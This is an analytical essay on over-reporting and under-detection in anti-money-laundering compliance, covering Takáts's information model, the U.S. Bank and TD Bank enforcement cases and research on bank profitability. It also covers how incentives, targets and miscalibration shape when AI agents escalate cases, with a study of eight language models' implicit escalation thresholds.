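With a fine of a few hundred dollars, the bank would rather risk the fine than monitor. (For some fines somewhat below the working range, the model has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to one fixed choice.) Above the range, the bank monitors and reports everything. The number of prosecutions is then the same as with no fine, but society is worse off because the bank has spent $60,000 on monitoring and reports that contain no information. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that shows tax revenue falling once rates get too high.

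The collapse is sudden because the signal has only two values. A real bank has many degrees of suspicion, so each increase in the fine would presumably make it report transactions that are slightly less suspicious than before.

### Lower fines or a fee per report

The obvious remedy is to lower the fine until it is back in the range. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank for some period if it has a good reporting record.

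A lower fine is not always enough, because the range may not exist. The lower limit is below the upper one only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

In the example, this means monitoring may cost at most 7.2 times as much as a report. Costs of $10 and $50 are well within that limit. But if a report costs $1, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

Takáts therefore proposes charging banks for each report, because each one makes all the others slightly less informative and, without a fee, no bank pays for that. With a fee of $1 on top of the $1 cost, fines between about $9,400 and $13,400 work again. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each bank think before it files.

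The fee applies to well-founded reports too, so the minimum fine has to go up a little to keep the bank reporting them. A small institution that rarely sees laundering might also decide that a doubtful but genuine suspicion isn't worth the money.

Surprisingly, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by half, the government investigates all transactions harder, including unreported ones, so the bank is more likely to be caught failing to report laundering. The highest fine that works then falls from $336,000 to $224,000, and an unchanged fine of $300,000, which used to work, makes the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that the higher fines that followed the Patriot Act of 2001 were an understandable mistake.

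He also argues that officials who don't know the right fine should err on the low side, because too high a fine is worse than none. This advice matters because I₀, α and δ are all unknown in practice. But it depends on the extreme case in which reports become worthless. If overfiled reports still contain some information, a fine that is too high may do less damage than one that is too low.

### Which assumptions hold up?

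The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a report is just a yes or a no. A real suspicious activity report (SAR) includes a written account of what the bank saw, so an investigator can tell a strong report from a weak one, but only by reading it.

How investigators use the reports also matters. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, 61.4 million from agencies with the data built into their own systems. If a detective looks up a suspect by name, a million weak reports about other people do little harm. Dilution is a much bigger problem for an analyst who reads new reports to find unknown suspects. Still, 90 percent of the roughly 1,400 users who answered a FinCEN survey said the data helped them find new leads, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

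Takáts's assumption that banks are penalized only for misses is better supported. Regulators formally fine a bank for lacking proper procedures, not for missing a particular launderer, but he points out that they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. He also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. A bank can partly avoid this problem by recording why it closed an alert, provided its examiner accepts a reasonable decision that turned out wrong. Fox's stories about examiners counting SARs suggest that in 2004 many banks could not rely on their examiners to do so.

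The bank in Takáts's model is also risk neutral, meaning it cares only about the average cost. Real banks are probably more risk averse. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which issued three civil penalties in fiscal 2025, totalling over $1.3 billion. Other agencies impose penalties too, but a bank's chance of a huge fine in any one year is small. Compliance officers who could lose their jobs over such a fine may still file reports as if it were likely.

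Finally, the model has a single bank, but in reality thousands of institutions dilute each other's reports, some much more than others. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), the ten largest filers sent about 45 percent of that year's SARs, or roughly 2.1 million. A change of policy at a few of these filers would visibly change the total, while more careful filing by one small bank would not.

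### Did more reports lead to fewer prosecutions?

Takáts compared his predictions with US data from 1996, when SARs began, to about 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for failures to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. Estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed at around 8 percent of US GDP.

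This matches the model's prediction but is weak evidence for the model. The data cover only eight years of prosecutions and include no comparison group. Prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act and before FinCEN issued its first fines for failures to file, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The count also leaves out cases in which a SAR helped convict someone of a more serious crime. The estimates of laundering consist mostly of tax evasion and are far too rough to show that laundering stayed constant.

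The best support for defensive filing comes from FinCEN, which received the reports. Takáts quotes its 2005 statement that banks seemed increasingly convinced they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This supports the claim about the banks' motive, but it doesn't show that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions.

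### Other reasons for the growth

Financial institutions filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2004. In fiscal 2024 they filed 4.7 million, an average of 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). The next year they filed 4.8 million, roughly seven times the 2004 figure. Forvis Mazars put the total since 1996 at more than 47 million.

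A good part of the early growth came not from fear but from regulators extending the duty to report to casinos, money transmitters and other businesses. Takáts separates the effect of these added businesses in a footnote. The yearly increase in all SARs rose from about 20,000 before 2001 to 121,000 afterwards, and deposit-takers account for only about a quarter of that acceleration. In 2025, businesses other than banks, savings associations and credit unions still filed nearly half of all SARs.

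More crime explains some of the rest. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises an analysis of reports linked to suspected human smuggling. These fell 62 percent, from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, which coincided with a large drop in illegal crossings of the US border with Mexico. If institutions filed purely to protect themselves, we wouldn't expect such a sharp fall. But we can't infer much about banks from it, because money services businesses filed 97 percent of the smuggling reports, which make up well under 1 percent of all SARs. Total filings kept rising in 2025.

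In the same analysis, the number of reports was a poor guide to the money involved. Banks and other deposit-takers filed about 3 percent of the smuggling reports, but those reports accounted for 61 percent of the dollar value. They averaged nearly $1.5 million each, compared with about $8,000 for reports from money services businesses.

Some kinds of fraud have also grown. Forvis Mazars says that cyber-related SARs rose by 30 percent in 2025, and that financial exploitation of the elderly, traditionally about 1 percent of filings, now exceeds 2 percent. But the most common category for banks in 2025 was suspicion about the source of funds, just ahead of transactions with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose. Check fraud had been the most common in each of the three previous years. Defensive filing would put vague categories at the top, but laundering also normally looks this vague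 to a bank that can see only its own side of a transaction.

The number of SARs can also rise without a rise in the number of suspects, because several reports can concern one person. Banks file again when suspicious activity continues, and two banks may report the same customer. In the FBI's programme for complex financial crime, 5,257 people under investigation appeared in 14,167 SARs in fiscal 2025, an average of 2.7 each. The average for all customers is probably lower, because the FBI already had reason to investigate these people.

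Better detection is the hardest explanation to tell apart from defensive filing, since either one raises the total. The extra reports should be about as useful as the old ones if detection improved, but less useful if banks are filing out of fear. Checking this would require tracking the usefulness of newly added reports over many years, which the published totals can't show. Defensive filing is real, according to officials who dealt with it, but nobody has shown how much of the sevenfold growth it explains.

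### A fine for reporting too much

In March 2025 the German financial regulator, BaFin, sanctioned a payment company partly for its false positives, which is close to what Takáts had in mind. *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports*, a commentary by the law firm White & Case, doesn't name the company but says it was sanctioned for lacking a proper organisation and data system for detecting suspicious transactions. BaFin treated the unsubstantiated reports the company regularly sent as evidence of that failure. White & Case calls this BaFin's first sanction over excessive, unfiltered reports.

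The company was almost certainly Ratepay. Vixio's *German Regulator Fines Nexi €30,000 Over AML Failings* (2025) reports that BaFin fined Ratepay €25,000 that month for submitting unsubstantiated reports of suspected money laundering.

The reports must have been quite poor, because German law sets a very low bar for suspicion, much lower than prosecutors need to open a criminal investigation, and companies are supposed to report without first investigating whether a crime took place. White & Case says BaFin has not disclosed its precise reasons, so other companies can't tell how many bad reports are too many, or how bad a report has to be to count.

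Ratepay's fine is also small next to BaFin's penalties for reporting late. BaFin fined Deutsche Bank €170,000 for delayed reports (*Money laundering prevention*, 2023). The online bank N26 paid €9.2 million, 368 times Ratepay's fine, for systematically reporting late in 2022 (Finextra, *BaFin fines N26 €9.2m over late money laundering reports*). The companies differ in size and the failures in scale, so the ratio doesn't measure how BaFin weighs the two errors against each other. But a German compliance officer who looked at these cases would still find it safer to report too much than too late.

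The sanction is also less precise than a fee. A fee makes every report slightly more expensive, including the first, while a rare fine for a bad system matters only once a company's reports are so poor that the regulator notices. The fine's one advantage is that a company with well-founded suspicions pays nothing.

White & Case reads BaFin's decision as a demand for monitoring systems that keep plainly unsuspicious transactions from reaching the authorities. Companies may automate the assessment of alerts, but they need a dedicated review process and sample checks, and the anti-money-laundering officer must examine potentially suspicious transactions by hand. A German company that set its software to pass everything on would therefore overload its own officer before it overloaded the authorities.

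### The same incentive in an agent

Nothing in the crying-wolf argument is specific to banks. Takáts applies it to manufacturers, who can be sued for leaving out a warning but not for adding a useless one, so customers stop reading them. He suspects something similar in company reporting, where the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. (Companies also became more complicated over those fifty years, so the page count alone proves little.)

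An AI agent that filters cases pays no fine and has no career to protect, so whether it has the bank's incentive depends on how people train, instruct and measure it. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a penalty of 20 points for each miss and no penalty for a needless escalation. The agent gets its best score by escalating everything, and training doesn't reward it for learning which cases are doubtful. If each escalation instead carries a penalty of half a point, the best policy is to escalate only cases with more than a 2.5 percent chance of deserving it. This is the same threshold as in the $50 and $2,000 example, and the half-point penalty serves the same purpose as Takáts's fee.

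Written instructions can have the same flaw. "Escalate if in doubt" addresses the risk of a miss but not the reviewer's time. The instruction may well come from a compliance department that is afraid of fines and writes the bank's own defensiveness into the agent's prompt. A manager who checks closed cases for misses but never counts needless escalations creates the same problem. Whoever maintains the agent will learn to make it more cautious after every bad audit, and nobody will have a reason to reverse the change.

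Takáts's model depends most on the assumption that the bank cannot send its estimate and reasons along with a case. An organisation can, however, have its agent send both to the reviewer. If the estimates are good, the reviewer can start with the strongest cases, and an agent that escalates too many does much less harm. If every case arrives with the same "needs review" label, the reviewer, like Takáts's government, cannot tell which cases are strongest.

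Agents also change the bank's incentives, because they make reports cheaper by gathering evidence and drafting narratives. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology would encourage banks to cry wolf by lowering the cost of reports. In the example, when a report costs $50, the bank reports everything once the fine reaches about $336,000. When a report costs $5, that threshold falls to about $34,000. A bank that was filing selectively under a $100,000 fine would then start reporting everything, even if its agent judged each case exactly as well as the analysts had.

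## Why do other filters hold back too much?

Bank staff report too many of the cases they see because they fear fines, but many cases never reach them. Every alert costs money to review, so a bank can save money by setting its software to raise fewer alerts. Banks call this alert tuning and often have good reasons for it, but outsiders can't easily tell a well-tuned filter from one tightened to save on staff.

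### How a bank tunes its alerts

Monitoring software checks transactions against a set of scenarios, each describing one pattern that may indicate laundering. TD Bank had about 40 of them in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2024. Suppose one scenario flags personal customers who deposit a lot of cash within 15 days. A bank would tune it roughly as follows:

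1. Staff decide which transactions the scenario covers, for example whether it includes deposits at cash machines as well as at the counter.
2. They divide customers into segments, because $20,000 in cash is odd for a student and normal for a restaurant. TD separated personal from business accounts, but it applied the same dollar limits to a Fortune 500 company and a sole trader.
3. They set a threshold for each segment, often starting from the vendor's default. Here it is $20,000 for personal customers.
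4. They decide what to do about repeats. A customer who triggers an alert in March may trigger another in April for the same innocent reason, so the bank may suppress new alerts on that account for a while.
5. They test above the threshold. If nearly all alerts between $20,000 and $25,000 turn out to be false positives, the threshold may be too low.
6. They test below it. Investigators take a sample of customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000, whom the software ignored, and review them as if they had triggered alerts.
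7. Somebody with authority decides whether to move the threshold and records the reasons.

Below-threshold testing can show that a filter is too tight, and roughly by how much. Suppose 2,000 customers a month fall between $15,000 and $20,000, and investigators review 200 of them and file SARs on 20. The bank can expect to be missing about 200 reportable customers a month in this band. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 130 to 300, but even 130 would be 6.5 percent of the band. If a review costs $50 and a miss costs $2,000, reviewing the band pays for itself at 2.5 percent.

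The test covers only cases near the threshold, so a launderer who deposits $4,000 is too far below it to be in the sample. If the bank never feeds checks into the software, checks have no threshold to test below. A random sample of everything the filter closed would include such cases, but the bank would have to review many more files to find them.

Testing above the line also takes almost no extra work, because investigators review those alerts anyway, and a bad result reduces their future workload. Testing below the line takes extra hours, and a bad result adds work every month from then on. A bank short of staff will therefore find it much easier to raise thresholds than to lower them.

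### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country, started using a monitoring system called Searchspace in 2004. One part of it gave accounts and customers a risk score each month. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this part to raise a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a certain level, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). The bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

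With a cap like this, whether anyone reviews a customer depends on the other customers' scores. Someone with a very high score raises no alert if 500 others score higher that month.

The bank also had 22 rule-based scenarios, called queries. It capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most, as FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes. FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. By 2007, an employee had written that the number of query alerts the team worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

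Under a separate rule, the queries raised no new alert for an account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had ended in a SAR. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013, meaning roughly that reviewers could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. Even when the system did raise an alert, the bank might not review it. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, triggered alerts on wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

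U.S. Bank's managers knew it was missing suspicious transactions because it had been running below-threshold tests since 2007. In November 2011, its anti-money-laundering staff concluded that an average of 50 percent of the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a SAR. The Department of Justice gives a range of 30 to 80 percent. Nineteen large banks filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts in 2017, so the cases U.S. Bank was ignoring were about twelve times as likely to lead to a SAR as an ordinary alert at those banks. The tests showed that U.S. Bank was reviewing too few alerts, something industry averages can't show.

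Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had already warned the chief compliance officer, in a December 2009 memo, that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews. The memo also described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed an ongoing problem it was not fixing.

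The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned U.S. Bank several times not to base the amount of monitoring it did on the size of its staff. The bank's officials avoided telling the OCC about the caps. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors assured them that the regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 employees prepared slides for the chief executive that mentioned alert caps, missed SARs and possible fines. The chief compliance officer removed the mentions of the caps and added good news.

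The caps came to light only after the OCC's questions led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers in June 2014. The bank later reran its monitoring without the caps and other flaws, mostly for six-month periods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the SARs to suppressed alerts, while the Justice Department attributes only 987 to lifting the caps and widening query coverage. FinCEN's figure fits the total better, since the complaint's figures for the other two parts of the look-back add up to only 567.

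About one look-back alert in eleven led to a SAR, more than twice the usual rate at large banks. But a bank under an OCC order has a strong incentive to file when in doubt, so some of these SARs may have been defensive. The 2011 tests are better evidence, because the bank's own staff ran them years before the penalty.

Some caps did more damage than others. A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the scoring system's monthly limit at 1,000 instead of cutting it to 500. Those SARs would have come from up to 16,500 more alerts, or about one SAR for every 29 alerts, which is close to the normal rate for large banks. When the consultant sampled 68 accounts that fell below the query limits in 2013, 26 (38 percent) were productive or potentially productive. If the bank could do only a fixed number of extra reviews,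 it should have started with the alerts from the queries.

FinCEN fined U.S. Bank $185 million. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the total of fines and forfeitures at more than $613 million, though only part of that concerned the caps. The nineteen banks in the 2017 survey spent about $171,000 a year per employee on this work. At that rate, the bank could have doubled a team of 30 for five years for about $26 million.

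The caps were a bad deal for the bank in hindsight, but its managers benefited from the savings every year, and the bank paid for the caps only long afterwards. FinCEN later tried to make a manager pay too. In 2020 it fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's chief operational risk officer from June 2012 to June 2014, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said LaFontaine had been warned that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". LaFontaine had left the bank more than five years before the fine.

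### What TD Bank never monitored

U.S. Bank's software scored the transactions whose alerts it suppressed, but TD Bank left 92 percent of its transactions, or 74 percent by value, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. That came to 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments. Most of this money was presumably clean, and the Department of Justice describes it as a mix of lower and higher risks.

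Employees found this gap by asking what the system covered. Below-threshold testing would not have found it. In 2012, employees proposed a scenario for ACH payments, but an executive rejected it. Others raised the gap again in 2019 and 2020 without success.

The main reason was money. Under TD's "flat cost paradigm", no department was supposed to spend more than it had the year before. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. The two executives in charge cited staying within the budget rule in their own performance reviews. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the programme had more than 70,000 backlogged alerts in 2018. (TD neither admits nor denies the parts of this order that go beyond its plea.) With a fixed budget and a backlog, any new scenario made things worse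 for the people who had to approve it. In 2021, managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

Almost all of TD's changes to its filter therefore made it flag less. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries, executives approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could remove countries from the list but not add new ones. In 2011 the bank had switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them. They stayed off until late 2022, and two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank without triggering them.

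A scenario can also be switched on and catch almost nothing. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. One flagged personal accounts that received at least $10,000 within five business days, but TD limited Zelle transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use the full 30-day limit within five business days to reach the threshold. TD expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, yet it told the OCC that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Testing just below the threshold would not have helped, because hardly any Zelle activity came near it.

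TD's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case. After U.S. Bank settled in February 2018, a senior compliance officer assured an internal TD committee that TD tested below the threshold of every scenario, unlike U.S. Bank, which had "either ignored or discontinued" its tests. TD had effectively stopped testing by then, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

When TD compared its old system with a planned replacement in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts. FinCEN says executives attended at least four presentations on the difference over the next six months but did not tell regulators or add other controls.

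Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, tried many institutions and put most of his money through TD because he found its rules by far the most permissive. FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and required a look-back by an independent consultant. TD's guilty plea was part of a separate $1.8 billion settlement, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

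### Does pressure for profit make banks lax?

We can't tell from two scandals how common this is. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, looks for a general link between banks' profits and how strictly they report. In their model, a lax bank reports only the risky customers it has unfavorable information about, while a strict bank also reports those it can't judge. Criminals find out which banks are lax, for example from how many questions the staff ask, and take their money there. The lax bank earns more but risks fines. A bank with thin profits has more reason to take that risk, because it can't lose more than it has and so has less to lose from a large fine than a bank with healthy profits.

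A lax bank reports a smaller share of its risky customers than a strict bank but attracts more of them, so it may file more or fewer SARs. Suppose 20 percent of risky customers are launderers, and a bank can tell whether a risky customer is a launderer in half of cases. A lax bank reports only the launderers it recognises, who are 10 percent of its risky customers. A strict bank also reports the 50 percent it is unsure about, for a total of 60 percent. The lax bank therefore files more SARs only if it attracts more than six times as many risky customers. If banks can tell in 90 percent of cases, the shares are 18 and 28 percent, and 1.6 times as many risky customers is enough.

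FinCEN publishes SAR numbers by county but not by bank. The researchers therefore gave each county a profitability score, weighting each bank by its share of local deposits, and compared the scores with the number of money-laundering SARs per resident. Counties with less profitable banks had more of these SARs per resident. The difference was 1.7 percent for one standard deviation in return on assets and about 4 percent for one standard deviation in interest margins.

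That correlation could come from the local economy, so the researchers also used the shale gas boom. Banks with branches in the shale regions received a large inflow of deposits, which strengthened their branches in other states. Counties outside the shale states whose banks had benefited more filed 4 to 9 percent fewer SARs for a typical difference in exposure. Gas production in Texas is unlikely to change the amount of crime in Oregon, so this is much better evidence that banks' finances affect SAR numbers.

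The evidence linking SAR numbers to laxness is weaker, because the researchers inferred how strict each bank was from a statistical model, fitted to both SARs and later penalties, rather than observing it. They estimated that a fall of 0.1 percentage points in return on assets makes a bank 11.6 percent less likely to report a suspicious transaction, and that the laxest tenth of banks had about 30 percent more criminal customers than the strictest tenth. Both results depend on the model's assumptions about how criminals choose banks and how banks get caught.

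Less profitable banks might also file more SARs because they fear fines more. Gao and colleagues reject this explanation because banks that filed more SARs were more likely to be penalized later, which wouldn't happen if the extra SARs were filed only as a precaution. But a bank that expects an investigation may well start filing more, which would produce the same pattern.

Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found, in their *Internet Appendix*, that more profitable banks advertised more jobs overall, and more in sales, but no more for examiners. This counts against another possible explanation, that profitable banks can afford better screening, but it also makes it less clear what their greater strictness consists of.

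TD Bank was making good profits, so it doesn't fit the version of the theory in which a weak bank gambles. It better fits an extension in the appendix, in which managers are rewarded for meeting an earnings target. The evidence for this extension is thin: counties with more banks that met or beat analysts' forecasts by at most one cent had about 1 percent more SARs. Sze's choice of TD, however, matches the model's prediction of how a launderer would behave.

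If the researchers are right, a bank's SAR total is a poor measure of its vigilance, because a lax bank can file more SARs than a strict one.

### Reporting too much and detecting too little

A bank can easily file defensively and suppress alerts at the same time, because the two happen at different stages. Once an alert exists, the bank has a record with a date and an analyst's name on it, so the analyst has the usual reason to file defensively. If the software never raises the alert, there is no file, deadline or responsible analyst, and the bank saves the entire cost of the review. Analysts therefore tend to report the alerts they get, while whoever controls the budget would rather have fewer of them.

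In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 possible alerts deserve attention. A manager sets the threshold so that the software raises only the top 200, which include 40 of the 50. Nervous analysts then file SARs on 100 of the 200, including those 40. The bank has sent the government 60 needless reports and missed ten real cases. Yet half of its alerts lead to a SAR, which looks excellent compared with the usual one in 25. A low false-positive rate can therefore also result from suppression, and a regulator who sees one should ask what happened to the alerts below the threshold.

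Both banks produced plenty of paperwork while they missed laundering. At U.S. Bank, the number of SARs was rising significantly in 2009, while the caps were in place. TD filed more than 500 of the compulsory reports on large cash transactions for over $400 million that Sze deposited, without naming him as the depositor. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* reports on a study co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter, which found that banks fail to stop laundering even as their countermeasures freeze innocent people's assets.

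Regulators eventually punished both banks for alerts their systems never generated, and the damage can go beyond the fine. Gao and colleagues studied 137 money-laundering violations between 2000 and 2019 and found that a bank's local deposits fell by about 4.7 percent afterwards, compared with other banks in the same county. But U.S. Bank had capped its alerts for at least five years before anyone outside the bank acted, and TD's gap in ACH monitoring lasted more than a decade.

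This complicates Takáts's advice to lower fines. Lower fines would make analysts less afraid to close doubtful alerts, but managers would also risk less by suppressing alerts. Regulators could avoid this by being lenient when an analyst's documented decision turns out to be wrong and heavily penalizing banks that hide or ignore their own test results.

### Agents with a target for closed cases

AI agents could reduce this problem. If an agent can review an alert for a few cents, a bank no longer needs to suppress it to save money, and TD could have afforded to monitor its checks. But the agent still passes some alerts to people, whose reviews cost as much as before. The bank is then under pressure to save money by limiting what the agent escalates, rather than by adjusting the monitoring software's thresholds.

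Vendors and consultants such as Unit21 and McKinsey already describe success as fewer false positives or fewer cases for people to handle. These figures don't measure how many cases the agents wrongly closed.

If a bank turns such a figure into a target, it again caps escalations, this time as a percentage of alerts. Suppose the agent must close 90 percent of alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts it can escalate 100, which is enough if 50 deserve attention and the agent ranks them well. If a new laundering ring raises the number that deserve attention to 150, the agent has to miss at least 50 of them, however good it is. A percentage is less harmful than U.S. Bank's fixed number because the number of reviews grows with the number of alerts. But it doesn't grow when a larger share of the alerts is serious.

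TD's rule for country lists was a volume target in practice, since managers judged each change by whether it added alerts. The case is good evidence of what people do to a filter under such a target, but weaker evidence of what agents would do, because agents may follow their written instructions even when a manager would like fewer cases.

Payment can have the same effect as a target. Suppose a vendor earns a fee w for each alert its agent closes and pays the bank D for each miss that the bank discovers. If p is the probability that an alert deserves attention and d the probability that the bank discovers a miss, the vendor gains by closing the alert when

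p < w / (d × D).

With a fee of $1, a payment of $2,000 and a 2 percent chance of discovery, the vendor's threshold is 2.5 percent, which is also the right threshold for a bank that spends $50 on each review and loses $2,000 on each miss. If the bank discovers only 0.5 percent of misses, the vendor's threshold rises to 10 percent. In the earlier ranking of 1,000 alerts, the vendor would close the second 200, of which 4 percent deserve attention, and miss eight more real cases. If the bank discovered every miss, the threshold would be 0.05 percent and the agent would escalate far too much. The contract works only if the bank knows roughly what share of misses it discovers.

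Customer service has an equivalent measure, the containment or deflection rate, the share of customers using an automated service who never reach a person. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves the problem for 600, another 150 give up, and 250 get through to an employee. Containment is 75 percent, though the chatbot helped only 60 percent of customers. If the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find and 50 more customers give up, containment rises to 80 percent even though the chatbot hasn't solved any more problems. A company can ask customers afterwards whether it solved their problem, but a bank can't rely on customers to say whether they were laundering money.

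Agents that tune the filter themselves may make it hold back even more. Suppose Unit21's rule-tuning agent is considering raising a trigger from five transactions to six. The bank has plenty of reviewed alerts with five transactions, so the agent can see that most were false positives. But if the software never raised an alert at four transactions, the agent has no outcomes from which to learn that the trigger should be lowered. The bank has to supply those outcomes by continuing to test activity below the trigger.

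## How well do language-model agents judge what to escalate?

To follow the cost rule, an agent must estimate how likely it is to be right and escalate when that estimate falls below the threshold its operator wants. Language models can fail at either step. A model may estimate that it is 95 percent accurate when it is 75 percent accurate, or it may estimate its accuracy correctly but apply a different threshold from the one its operator wants.

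### Eight models, eight thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the rule, also tested eight models from four families. They used questions for which they had records of what people actually decided: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each test had two turns:

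1. The model reads the scenario and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. It makes a prediction and explains it in one sentence.
2. The model sees its own prediction and either acts on it or escalates to a person.

The researchers used hints with different percentages to find how accurate a model has to be before it acts alone. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which it escalates half the time its implicit threshold. The prompts in this part didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. The last column shows how much worse than a review a mistake would have to be for each threshold to be correct under the cost rule.

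| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none fits |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. A bank that spends $50 on a review and loses $2,000 on a miss needs a threshold of 97.5 percent. If the models behaved the same way on the bank's alerts, six of the eight would close too many and the other two would escalate too many.

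Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. So a vendor that swaps models when benchmark results shift, as Unit21 does, may change a bank's escalation policy without anyone deciding to. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so these numbers are already of limited use. A bank would have to measure the threshold of whatever model it runs.

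### How accurate do the models think they are?

The researchers then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalates 30 percent of loan cases without the hint, and it also escalated 30 percent when the hint put its accuracy at 85 percent, they infer that its own estimate is about 85 percent.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 percent). Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 percent.

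An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments, so no single adjustment of the threshold would correct both errors.

Confidence and caution were also largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97 percent, yet was one of the two models with an implicit threshold over 100 percent. So frequent escalation doesn't show that an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

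The measure is indirect because nobody asked the models to rate their confidence numerically. A model might also escalate more without the hint because the prompt looks incomplete, and this would be recorded as low confidence.

### Telling the model what mistakes cost

To improve these decisions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent. They also tried letting the models reason for longer before answering. The scores below are the share of cases in which the model chose correctly between acting and escalating, given the accuracy in the hint.

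| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it had both the hint and longer reasoning. With longer reasoning alone, it predicted better but escalated less, which cancelled the benefit. GPT-5-mini improved with either remedy and improved most with both. The exact scores are rough because the runs with longer reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250. Even the best combination got about one case in eight wrong, although the hint supplied the accuracy and left only one multiplication to do.

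The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to copy the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After this training, the model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve tests and 98.3 percent of the time in the other. It did just as well on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

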